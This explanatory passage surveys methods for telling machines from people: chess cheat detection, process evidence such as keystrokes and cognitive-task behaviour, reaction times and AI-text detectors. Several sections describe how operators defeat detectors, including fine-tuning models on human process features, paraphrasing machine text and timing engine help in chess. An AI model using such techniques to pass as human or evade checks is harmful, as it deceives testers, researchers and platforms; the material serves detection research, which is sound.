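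People of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position, so no model could get close to 100%, and Maia-3's success rate of 57.1% is better than it may sound. But that rate doesn't measure whether Maia-3 would pass for a person, because a model could have the highest possible success rate and still play too well. Suppose 60% of players at some rating find the right move in a position, while the other 40% make various mistakes. A model that always plays the most probable move will get this position right every time. To fail as often as people do, it has to choose at random according to the probabilities, as Turing's digital computer did with the value of π.

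Developers can also start from a superhuman engine and teach it to play like ordinary people. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* used 256 million positions to adapt a trained network from the engine Leela Chess Zero into a single model that represents human play at every level from 400 to 2800. Other researchers imitate individual players, as in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), which uses a limited number of a player's games. Carlson notes in *Matilda* (2026) that adapting a model to one player used to take at least 5,000 games, while a recent system called Maia4All needs about 20.

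So where records of failure exist, a model can learn to fail at a chosen human level, and Gans's first reason for pessimism about such models does not apply. But the records also have to come from people. Carlson checked the accounts behind highly rated games on Lichess and found many that the site had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its terms. These accounts made up 12–42% of the unfiltered data at ratings of 2800 to 2900, 59–77% at 2900 to 3000, and 76–98% above 3000. Below 2500 the data were almost clean. A model trained on the unfiltered records would learn to imitate machine play as if it were elite human play. If machines come to fill in a large share of surveys or exams, a model trained on those records could likewise learn machine answers as human ones.

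At the highest ratings, however, Maia-3 played too weakly. Carlson added the engine Stockfish, which calculates the consequences of the moves that Maia-3 rates as likely. In fast games by verified humans rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. The improvement was greatest where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw that the human player had seen and avoided. Between 2500 and 2800, the engine made almost no difference. The result fits Gans's one-way constraint, since a model that is too weak can't imitate a very strong player until someone adds the missing strength. The evidence for players above 3000 is limited, though, because that group contained only 105 verified players.

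### Studying the test

A second objection is that an operator can study the test. Once a tester has published the items and the human scores, the operator can correct the machine's aim from 75% to 40% with one line in a prompt, provided the model can hit the target. Even if the scores are secret, the operator can put similar questions to real people. About 400 independent answers are enough to estimate a success rate of 40% to within five points, with 95% confidence. By collecting them, at modest expense, the operator would force the tester to use around 900 items instead of 18.

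The misjudgement is hard to exploit for long because the tester also needs to know how well people do. The tester can know that 75% is too high only if someone has measured people and found that they score 40%. If nobody has recorded human failures in a domain, the model is likely to be wrong about people, but the tester doesn't know how well they do either. Once someone has recorded them, the same data can be used to correct the model as well as to expose it. The tester's advantage lasts as long as the measurements stay private and the operator doesn't repeat them.

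Gans's result still leaves the tester with one advantage, because the operator needs to be wrong about only one domain for the tester to succeed. An operator with a 95% chance of estimating human ability well enough in any one domain has only a 36% chance of doing so in all of 20 unrelated domains. But a tester who doesn't know which domain the operator got wrong has to test them all, and 18 items in each of 20 domains makes 360 questions. It would be more practical to look for the mistake on a large group of known machines first and then give everyone else a short test of that domain, though this would work only until operators noticed.

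These difficulties suggest that capability inversion will catch machines whose operators make little effort, and new models for a while after release, but will be less reliable against operators who collect human data. Gans's claim that some inversions will remain exploitable seems most plausible for failures that people rarely write down and researchers rarely measure.

### When an ordinary score is useless

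A bot that fills in surveys is paid the same whether or not its answers show knowledge, so it loses nothing by holding back. A person who cheats at chess with an engine usually does so to win games they would otherwise lose. Limiting the engine to the cheat's own level would make the moves look natural, but it would also remove the advantage. To win those games, the cheat has to play better than they could alone, and a more accurate estimate of human ability doesn't change that.

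Keren (2026) reports in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that Chess.com, which has about 200 million members, closes around 100,000 accounts a month for breaking its fair-play rules. A few of these accounts have belonged to grandmasters, the highest rank of player.

### Comparing moves with an engine's choices

The simplest way to detect cheating in chess is to count how often a player's moves match an engine's first choice. The raw count is misleading, because strong players match engines more often than weak ones, and in some positions everyone finds the best move. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses a system designed by Kenneth Regan that corrects for both. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes how it works.

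For each position, an engine scores the candidate moves. Regan's model uses the gaps between these scores to estimate the probability *rᵢ* that a player of a given strength would choose the engine's first move. If one move is much better than the rest, the probability is high, and if several are about equally good, it is lower. Two quantities, one for a player's sensitivity to small differences between moves and one for consistency, represent the player's skill. Regan fitted the model to millions of games. If *M* is the number of times the player actually chose the engine's move, the test calculates

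*z* = (*M* − Σ*rᵢ*) / √(Σ*rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)),

which is the surplus of engine moves divided by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. In practice, a value of about 4 leads to a flag. A second version of the test uses the size of the player's mistakes.

Suppose a player of some rating has a 50% chance of matching the engine on every move. In one game of 40 moves, the expected number of matches is 20, and *z* reaches 4 only at 33 matches. Over 250 moves, the expected number is 125, and *z* reaches 4 at 157 matches, or 63% of moves. One game therefore seldom proves much, but a moderate surplus of matches over a whole tournament can.

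An honest player has about one chance in 32,000 of exceeding 4. That is reassuring in a single case, but a site that tested a million honest players once each would flag about 32 of them, and retesting them after every event would flag more. Regan warns about this problem, which he calls the "Look-Elsewhere Effect".

In November 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly and wrongly suggested that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura had cheated at online blitz, a fast form of chess. Nakamura had scored 45.5 points out of 46, which Kramnik thought too improbable to be honest. Turk and Polson call this the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of treating an unlikely result as if it made guilt likely. A player who beats certain opponents 97% of the time has about a 25% chance of winning 46 games in a row against them, and someone who plays thousands of games has many chances at such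 a run. Chess.com produced nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. A statistical analysis that Polson co-wrote put the probability of innocence at about 99.6%.

### A few engine moves per game

A cheat doesn't need help with every move. Keren measured the value of occasional help by having Stockfish play against itself at a strength of 1500 and letting a full-strength copy choose a few of White's moves. A win counted as 1 and a draw as half, and each average came from a million games.

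Without help, White scored 0.515. One strong move at a random moment made no difference, and five at random moments raised the average only to 0.585. Keren's best method estimates how much a strong move now would improve the final result and how much a later one is likely to, and intervenes only when waiting looks worse. This timing helped far more, with one move raising White's score to 0.705 and two raising it to 0.822. A simpler rule, which intervenes whenever the gain exceeds a set threshold, gave 0.907 with four moves.

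People would gain less because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. Keren compared the engine's games with human games at the same rating and suggests subtracting about 0.08 from the engine's score, which leaves 0.63 for a single well-chosen move. That is still worth roughly 85 rating points by the standard formula. However, the cheat would need to know when to ask for help, and Keren's method assumes a strong engine monitors the whole game.

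Help this limited is hard to detect from the total number of engine moves. In the example with a 50% chance of matching, two assisted moves at random moments add one match per game on average, and *z* takes about 160 games to reach 4. If the cheat asks for help only where they would have gone wrong, each assisted move adds a full match and about 40 games are enough. With 20 assisted moves at random moments, two games are enough. A cheat can also play a little worse on the other moves to bring the total back to normal, though this loses some points.

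Turk and Polson try to catch such cheats by the order of their moves. Honest players make more mistakes as positions become harder, while a cheat who saves the engine for difficult moments becomes more accurate there. Their main measure, called a Lévy area, is half the sum over all moves of

*c*(*t* − 1)*q*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)*q*(*t* − 1),

where *c*(*t*) is the difficulty of the position at move *t* and *q*(*t*) is the quality of the move played. It is positive when good moves tend to come just after difficult positions. After each game, the test multiplies a running total by a factor that reflects how unusual the game was, and it flags the player if the total reaches 100. Ville's inequality again limits false accusations to 1%, however often the organisers look, provided that the model of honest play is right and that games don't influence one another. Tired or demoralised players may break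 the second condition, as Turk and Polson acknowledge.

They tested the method on simulated players who took help on the moves that followed the hardest positions. Each match had 40 games, and each player made 40 moves per game.

| Assisted moves per game | Cheats caught during the match |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

This test would almost certainly miss a cheat who followed Keren's method and took one or two moves per game. The figures are for the order of moves alone, so Turk and Polson go too far in saying that they show the limits of any method based on move quality. In the 50% example, five assisted moves at random moments would bring *z* to 4 after about 26 games, so an ordinary count could catch some cheats whom this test misses.

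The order of moves helps catch a cheat whose totals look normal. Turk and Polson rearranged simulated honest games so that the best moves fell where they were most suspicious. The number of engine moves and the average error stayed the same, so Regan's test did no better than guessing. The new test caught 61% of these cheats within 40 games. It did poorly against cheats who took a little help on every move, but a test of totals caught them easily, so Turk and Polson recommend using both.

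All of these players are simulated, and the simulated cheats are easier to detect because they improve one move after a position becomes difficult. A real cheat would more naturally ask for help with the difficult move itself. If quality rises and falls together with difficulty at the same move, the two terms in the formula cancel and the Lévy area averages zero, as it does for honest players. In the simulation, the Lévy area provided nearly all of the signal. The test's other measures might catch such a cheat, but the published results don't establish that the test would work on real games.

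### Cheating with an engine that plays like a person

A chess player rated 1500 could cheat by setting a model such as Maia-3 to 1800 and copying its moves. Those moves would include the errors of an 1800 player, so a detector looking for computer-like moves might find nothing odd.

The moves and results would still be too good for a player rated 1500. Scoring 85% where the rating predicts 50% provides about 0.27 nats of evidence per game, ignoring draws, so the likelihood ratio reaches 100 after about 17 games. This is almost the same calculation as for the machine that aimed for 75% on items where people score 40%. A cheat who uses one well-timed engine move per game, and scores 0.63 instead of 0.51, is much harder to find. Based on results alone, the ratio would take about 160 games to reach 100, and the cheat's rating would have risen long before then, making the results look normal.

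This evidence shows only that a player is better than their rating. A talented child who has been studying all summer produces the same pattern. A player's history helps. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that cheats at Go are easier to catch when a long record shows a sudden increase in wins, though it concludes that detection can't be fully automatic. Keren suggests comparing a player's moves with a model of that player's own past games as well as with a model of people in general. This might distinguish the child from a cheat if the child's style had stayed the same while their mistakes became rarer, but a cheat could also train a model on their own games.

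How long the cheat needs to keep winning therefore matters as much as how well they play. If a player rated 1500 plays nine games at the 1800 level, the results alone give only about 2.4 nats of evidence, a likelihood ratio of around 11. Playing that well could be enough to win a weekend tournament, but the evidence is too weak to justify a ban. Someone who wants to hold a false rating for a year has to keep producing evidence in every game, at least until the rating catches up with their play.

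## Judging how an answer is produced

In chess, the order of good and bad moves can expose a cheat whose results look normal. Testers elsewhere can look for similar clues in how a witness arrives at an answer. This process evidence includes response times, the order of clicks, corrections, pointer movements, typing rhythm and the kinds of mistakes made. Testers want it because a model can easily disguise the answer itself. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an agent can write a fluent survey answer about a shampoo it has never used, and that nothing in the answer shows it hasn't used the product.

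### What a remote tester can observe

How much a tester can observe depends mainly on who controls the page. A website can run a script in the visitor's browser that logs each key press, paste, deletion, scroll and click, as well as the pointer's movements. The script can time a response from the moment the question appears, so a slow connection need not distort the measurement. Keyboards add small delays of their own. Gómez, Perea and Baciero (2025), in *The keyboards are (still) all right in response time experiments*, consider these delays acceptable for research, but a site judging one visitor can't average over many trials and people as researchers do.

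Someone chatting through an ordinary messaging service sees only when each finished message arrives, and a forum moderator sees only when a post was made. Phones usually provide no pointer path, because a finger leaves no trace between taps. No website can detect a second device on the desk.

Anyone who sets a question can see the mistakes in the answers. Agrawal writes in *Guilty until proven human* that agents treat a CAPTCHA's grid of pictures as nine separate problems, while people see one scene. Small or unclear objects are therefore hardest for people and easiest for agents, while following an object from tile to tile is easiest for people and hardest for agents. *A Framework for Detecting AI Agents in Online Research* proposes survey questions based on such weaknesses in models that read screenshots. These questions will work only as long as the models have those weaknesses.

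### Traces left by the software

For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website that recorded how visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven AI browsing agents about 1,000 times each and recruited 56 undergraduates. The agents tended to paste text or fill a field in one step, scroll in jumps and land on a target without moving the pointer across the page. The students typed more slowly and far less evenly. A classifier that used only behaviour made almost no mistakes, whereas one that used only browser properties, such as fonts and screen size, often confused one agent with another. Commercial bot detection from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, caught one of the seven agents.

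These agents were not set up to pass as people. Each student also contributed several sessions, so the same students probably appeared in both the training and test data, which would make the classifier's task easier.

Most of these traces come from the software that carries out the model's clicks, not from the model. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested this by removing every measure that depended on what the visitor was doing, such as whether the session involved typing, and detection did not get worse. The traces are strong evidence at present, but a developer could remove many of them by changing the software without changing the model. In the forum task, the agents' prompt included an instruction to type instead of pasting, and Anthropic's agent did so, although it normally filled in each field in one step.

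Checking how respondents typed was also the best of the survey tests that Zhang and colleagues tried. It flagged every commercial agent that had only general instructions to avoid detection and none of the 211 in-person participants. They deliberately accepted pasting patterns that autocomplete can produce.

### CogCAPTCHA30

A model still has to decide what to click, whatever software does the clicking. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in those decisions. Three of the four researchers have a commercial interest in the result because they work at Roundtable Technologies, which makes Proof of Human, a verification system for websites.

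CogCAPTCHA30 is a test battery consisting of an image CAPTCHA and 29 tasks from cognitive psychology, covering memory, perception, planning and decision-making. Each task has at most ten trials, takes less than a minute and generates new material every time. The analysis covers 97 people recruited through Prolific and 50 runs each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each trial, an AI agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, which separate software carried out.

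For every task, Rmus and colleagues recorded one output, such as the number of correct answers, and several process features, 129 in all. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws cards from four decks. Two offer large wins but larger losses in the long run, and the other two are safer. The output is the money earned, and the process features include how often the player stays with a deck after a win, leaves it after a loss, or repeats the previous choice regardless of the result. Two players can finish with the same money after playing differently.

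Rmus and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ detectably from people's, and the median *d* was 0.08. On the other 17, the median was 1.29. To compare the processes, they trained a classifier for each task and calculated how often it would rate a random agent run as more machine-like than a random person's, where guessing would give 50%.

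| Tasks | Classifier using the output only | Classifier using process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 with matching scores | 55% | 88% |
| 17 with different scores | 80% | 87% |

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* reports no correlation across the tasks between how well agents matched human scores and how closely their way of working resembled people's. However, the process classifiers did well on most tasks, and so little variation made any correlation hard to detect. The 88% on matched tasks is the firmer result. Rmus and colleagues call a test that uses evidence of how an answer is produced a Process Turing Test.

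A score of 88% is less useful to a website than it sounds. If the classifier's ratings of people and of agents follow bell curves of equal width, a site that wrongly flags 5% of people would catch about half of the agents with one such task. A site that wrongly flags only 1% would catch a quarter. A classifier that combined three tasks reached only 89%, although adding tasks should help.

Some of the difference may also come from the set-up. In one memory task, people saw coloured squares flash up and had to recall where one had been, but the agents' prompt included the picture, so they had nothing to remember. In another task, people were told that they would lose points for each tile they turned over. The agents' prompt left out this penalty, and the number of tiles turned over was one of the process features. The sample prompts also contain no instruction to act like a person.

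### Why the leading models looked less human

Rmus and colleagues converted three of the tasks to text to include two more models, Qwen and Centaur. They used a very small version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. Centaur is a large open model that researchers trained on 10.7 million human decisions from more than 160 psychology experiments. The table gives each model's average distance from people in process features, measured by Cohen's *d*, so lower values are more human-like.

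| Model | Average | Iowa gambling | Wisconsin card sorting | Information sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Qwen (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.15 |

Centaur leads because its training rewarded it for predicting what people choose, including their poor choices. These three tasks are also so common in psychology that it may have learnt from close variants of them. In post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, developers instead use examples that *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes as curated for helpful, polished and structured responses. Post-training makes large language models less human-like, according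 to the 2026 paper of that title by Binz, Akata and colleagues.

That doesn't explain Qwen's result, because the version in this study had also been through post-training. Its lead over the frontier models is also small. Each of the three came closer to people than Qwen did on one of the tasks, and a classifier labelled 6.8% of Qwen's runs as human, compared with 7.6% of GPT-5's. The frontier models worked from screenshots and Qwen from text, which may also have mattered. Perhaps a small model's inconsistent play happens to fall nearer to the human average. Roundtable concludes that models are becoming more capable without becoming more human. The Centaur result shows that training on human choices makes a difference, but the comparison with Qwen adds little to that.

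### Training a model to imitate the process

Rmus and colleagues then tried to defeat their own detector. They trained four sizes of Qwen and one 70-billion-parameter Llama model in two ways. The simpler way taught the model to predict each choice a person made. The other, process-level fine-tuning, added a penalty whenever the model's overall pattern of play differed from the human average. The quantity to minimise was

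*L* = *L*₀ + λ Σ *wₖ* ((*fₖ* − *μₖ*) / *σₖ*)²,

where *L*₀ is the error in predicting individual choices, *fₖ* is the model's value for process feature *k*, and *μₖ* and *σₖ* are the human average and standard deviation. The weights λ and *wₖ* set how much each part counts.

Suppose the model has just drawn from deck C and now gives the four decks probabilities of 0.15, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45. Its probability of repeating that choice is 0.30, and its probability of choosing a safe deck (C or D) is 0.75. If people chose safe decks 60% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the penalty for that feature would be ((0.75 − 0.60) / 0.20)², or about 0.56, before weighting. Training changes the probabilities to reduce the total.

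The next table shows how often a classifier labeled the trained models as human, averaged over the five sizes. Without this training, it labeled the same models as human about 11% of the time.

| What the classifier examined | Trained on choices | Trained on process features |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, features used in training | 42% | 66% |
| Same task, features withheld from training | 34% | 39% |
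| A different task | 17% | 20% |

In Roundtable's summary, the gap between people and machines disappears when the model has the features and the detector's objective, reappears when some features are withheld, and returns fully on new tasks. The numbers broadly support this. The largest model passed 90.5% of the time on the features it had trained on. "Fully" is a little too strong, though, since 20% is still almost double the rate without training. Centaur, which had no training on these particular features, passed 44% of the time on the first set and 43% on the withheld set, so broad exposure to human behaviour carried over better than drilling on a list. (An earlier analysis in the same preprint gives Centaur 79%.)

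The imitation covered only ten features, all calculated from choices. The models did not have to time a response or move a pointer, so the experiment does not show whether one system could match people in everything a website can record. But the process training was light, taking at most 180 steps on a single graphics processor with data from about 50 people.

### When many sites use the same detector

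An operator therefore needs to know what a detector measures, which is easier to find out when many sites use the same one. The operator also gains more by defeating a widely used detector. A company can keep its list of features secret, but the operator can learn something about it from each session that passes or fails. One agent also got past Zhang and colleagues' survey by knowing the tests.

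Agrawal argues that faking a process is far harder than faking an answer, because it requires reproducing the dynamics of a human brain in real time. But a website records clicks and choices, not brain activity. These records give more detail than a final score, but the machine's operator has to match only the details that the detector uses. The operator can get the human data needed for this by paying 50 people to do the tasks.

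Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks continually, so that models can't be trained for them. This is the best reply available, and the last row of the table supports it. However, the company must keep measuring people on every new task before it can judge anyone, and persistent operators can still get through. If a trained model passes a new task 20% of the time and attempts are independent, an account with three tries gets through 49% of the time. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) recommend several changing layers of defence, like those in commercial anti-bot systems, in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*. These layers at least force an operator to pass several tests at once.

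### Reaction times

Psychologists who run experiments online have long relied on reaction times, which seemed hard for software to fake. Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026), in *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, warned that this protection might be failing. In their experiment, 39 Prolific participants responded to a target after a cue that could point to the right or the wrong place. Van der Stigchel and colleagues looked for three properties of human reaction times:

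- The distribution has a long tail of slow responses.
- Conditions with a slower average also vary more.
- Each response time resembles the ones just before it.

Several participants lacked one or more of these properties and looked more like simulated bots, whose times the researchers had drawn at random from a bell curve. The researchers called for routine screening of all online reaction-time data, including published data.

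The comparison was weak because it included neither a real bot nor anyone known to be a person. A likelihood ratio requires knowing how often bots lack these properties and how often people do, and the comparison could establish neither rate. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, reanalysed the data alongside a similar offline experiment and found the suspicion unfounded. He also argued that building a bot for one experiment would not be worthwhile. Van der Stigchel's group accepted the statistical point, but in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* presented videos of bots built by prompting alone completing three standard tasks.

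*An AI agent can complete the Attention Network Test* provides the missing example of a bot. The researchers revised an agent seven times, studying its data after each attempt, and compared it with 796 people who had taken the same test. The final version had the long tail of slow responses and fell within the human range on every attention score. Its successive response times were too similar to one another, so a screen for near-zero correlation between them would have missed it. It still had a visible flaw, a second cluster of response times from moments when it failed to detect the stimulus. The work needed for this one task supports Chetverikov's point about cost, though better tools will reduce that work.

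Agents that nobody has adapted in this way are easier to spot. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran four inexpensive models through ten browser experiments, ten times each. The agents took up to ten times as long as people, mainly because a model had to process a screenshot before each response. Adding delays cannot hide this slowness, but it will shrink as the model service gets faster.

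Fernandez and colleagues therefore also checked relative speed, such as whether an agent responded faster on easy trials than on hard ones. The agents showed the expected human pattern in only 30 of 217 cases. They were much better at reproducing human preferences. In every session with enough data, the agent favoured saving more lives in moral dilemmas, so that preference doesn't help a tester tell machines from people. No people took these versions of the experiments, so the study can't show how often the tests would mistake a person for a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model, reproduced more of the human patterns than the cheaper models did, but the researchers ran it only once per task.

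### Records of writing

Process evidence can also help show who wrote a text. A writing-process record logs a document's insertions, deletions, pastes and pauses. If the record shows an essay taking shape over three hours, with false starts and a paragraph that moves twice, it is much better evidence that the writer composed the essay than the finished text is. A single 900-word paste provides no such evidence, though the writer may have drafted the words in another program.

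A record of typing doesn't prove that a person composed the text, because they could be typing out a chatbot's words. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants had to write stories without AI. The page opened in full-screen mode, monitored mouse and keyboard activity, and blocked pasting. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated participant could still have used an AI tool on another device and typed in the story with human-looking hesitation.

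The same gap affects surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) covers participants who ask a model for advice or a translation as well as those who hand over the whole task. If a person types out a model's answer, the keystrokes are still human. Zhang and colleagues accept that their tests may miss such help.

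A writing record therefore helps an honest writer answer an accusation more than it helps an examiner catch a determined cheat, particularly if the cheat controls the computer that produced it. An examiner can learn more by asking the writer to explain why a passage changed. Treating a missing record as evidence of guilt would be unfair to anyone who writes on paper first or never switched the logging on.

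### Disabled users and privacy

Several traces that mark an AI agent are also normal for some disabled people. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once. Many blind people use a screen reader and keyboard, so they may produce no pointer path. Someone who controls a computer with their eyes or a single switch may produce a very odd one. Tremor, fatigue and some medicines change the timing of responses. Password managers fill in forms for people with or without disabilities. In many of these cases, a detector correctly detects software operating the page, but a person is using that software.

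An average error rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of a site's visitors use a tool that the detector always flags, and it never flags anyone else. Its false-positive rate is only 1%, but it shuts out everyone who uses the tool. A validation sample of 211 people would include none of them about 12% of the time. The strongest results also come from narrow samples. The students in *FP-Agent* came from one university, and Rmus and colleagues recruited from one survey platform, so neither study shows how its detector would treat people who use a computer differently.

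Many of the tasks in CogCAPTCHA30 depend on sight, quick movement or memory. A site that used them would need another way in for people who can't do them, and operators would have their agents use it if it were easier.

Process evidence is also personal data. People's typing rhythms are distinctive enough to help identify them, and a full record of keystrokes includes sentences the person decided not to send. Choices in a cognitive task may reveal more. Rmus and colleagues trace their digit-span task to an adult intelligence test, and their information-sampling task to research on impulsivity in current and former drug users. Ten trials would be a poor basis for a diagnosis, but a company that collected them from the same person on many sites could learn a lot about that person's memory or impulsiveness.

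Some safeguards are simple. The researchers in the story-writing experiment monitored activity without saving it, and Wang and colleagues scrambled internet addresses before storing them. A site could also calculate a few features in the browser and discard the raw log, but it would then have less evidence to show a visitor who disputed the verdict. Roundtable calls its product "invisible", which saves people the trouble of a puzzle, but visitors who don't know that a site is testing them can't object or ask for an alternative.

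## Telling machine-written text from human text

A teacher marking an essay or a moderator reading a suspicious post usually has only the text, with no record of how the writer produced it and no chance to ask questions. Turing's interrogator, by contrast, can choose each question after seeing the last answer. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that this never makes a tester worse off, because the tester could always ignore the answers and read from a fixed list.

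Word choice can still expose a machine that is hiding its abilities. A model can conceal what it knows by replying "I don't know", but when it writes an essay it has to choose hundreds of words, and it doesn't choose them quite as people do. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's games fooled many human judges and language models but hardly affected GPTZero, a detector that looks for such differences.

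### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one, usually a fairly probable one. The oldest detectors run a finished text through a language model and check how probable each word was. The usual measure is perplexity, which is low for predictable text. If the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as though there had been four equally likely choices each time. Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, GPTZero uses perplexity together with burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies through a text. Text that appeared many times in a model's training data also has low perplexity, so the US Declaration of Independence can look machine-written.

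DetectGPT, a method from 2023, compares a text with slightly rewritten versions of itself. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) explains that a model's own writing tends to be near a peak of probability, so most small changes make it less probable. Changes to human writing have a less consistent effect. The comparison works best with the model that wrote the text, but testers often don't know which model that was.

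Pangram and Originality.ai, two other commercial detectors, are classifiers trained on labelled human and machine texts. Pangram's developers also search for human texts that the classifier mistakes for machine-written ones and train it on those. The drawback of trained classifiers is that developers have to keep training them on text from new models.

Detectors trained to spot machine text seem to catch more of it than those that rely on word probabilities. *MELD* (2026) compares detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. On unaltered machine text, its own trained classifier caught 99.4%, while two tools that rely on word probabilities, Binoculars and the older GLTR, caught 69.5% and 45.6%.

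### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit on the AUROC of any detector. The AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The limit on detection depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between machine and human writing. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. For example, if 60% of machine texts and 40% of human texts have some property, and no other property separates them better, TV is 0.2. TV ranges from 0, when the two sources are identical, to 1, when they never produce the same text.

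The share of machine texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can therefore catch no more than 21% of machine texts. Applying this limit at every possible setting of the detector gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

For TV = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. A better algorithm can approach this figure but can't exceed it.

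Sadasivan and colleagues warned that more advanced models might write text that is closer to human text, and they showed that an operator can deliberately make machine text harder to detect. They had a second model paraphrase machine-written news passages several times. The AUROC of detectors that use word probabilities fell from 0.965 to 0.252, meaning they usually ranked the paraphrased text as more human than real human text. One of OpenAI's trained detectors, set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, caught all of the machine text before paraphrasing and 60% after.

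Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a tester can often collect more evidence, for example from the many posts of a Twitter account. Suppose machine and human texts differ only in one property, which appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, and the tester judges an account by whether most of its posts have it. The tester is right 60% of the time with one post, 85% with 25 posts and about 98% with 101. Longer texts can help in the same way. As with CAPTCHA puzzles, the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between machines and humans, measured here by total variation distance (TV).

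Both results are true because TV depends on how much text the tester can see. In this example it is 0.2 for one post and about 0.96 for a set of 101. Schnell likewise notes that Sadasivan and colleagues study what happens when the two kinds of writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues study how much evidence a remaining difference can provide. A moderator may have hundreds of posts from one account, while a teacher may have only one essay. The calculation also assumes that the posts are independent and come from one source. An account is harder to classify if a person writes half of its posts and a model writes the rest. If an operator removes the difference completely, more text doesn't help.

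### Audits of commercial detectors

Researchers have to measure how well detectors work because the mathematics doesn't determine how far apart human and machine writing are. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) took 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models each write a matching passage for every one. The table gives the results when a score of 0.5 or more counts as machine-written. It shows a range for misses because the rate depended on which model had written the text.

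| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

The last row shows why a detection rate means little by itself. RoBERTa, trained on text from the much older GPT-2, caught at least 98% of machine passages only because it flagged almost every passage, including those written by people.

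Epoch AI tested newer versions in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 established authors, all from before ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote passages of about the same length, working either from a short, plain prompt or from five passages by one of the authors, whose style they had to imitate.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain prompt, missed | Imitation, missed | Scientific imitation, missed |
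|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch would reduce Pangram's overall miss rate for imitation to 6%. Still, five sample passages and an instruction were enough to get a noticeable share of text past every detector. Pangram did worst on scientific writing by Gemini, missing 16 of 33 passages.

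### The newest test

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Frontier models need only one text*, on 1 December 2026. It covered 36,427 documents from 24 existing datasets. It also tested general-purpose language models as detectors, by giving them one document and asking who wrote it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker.

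The share of machine-written texts a detector catches can't exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by more than TV, so these figures imply that TV is at least about 0.97 for these documents. The warning that better models would become indistinguishable from people has therefore not yet come true for text that nobody has tried to disguise. Asking a model to judge used to work poorly. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 55% of texts correctly, while Claude Fable 5.2 judged 94% correctly.

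Machine writing is distinctive enough that some models can tell which company's model wrote a text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. They did much worse with other companies' models, and they attributed nearly all of the text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude.

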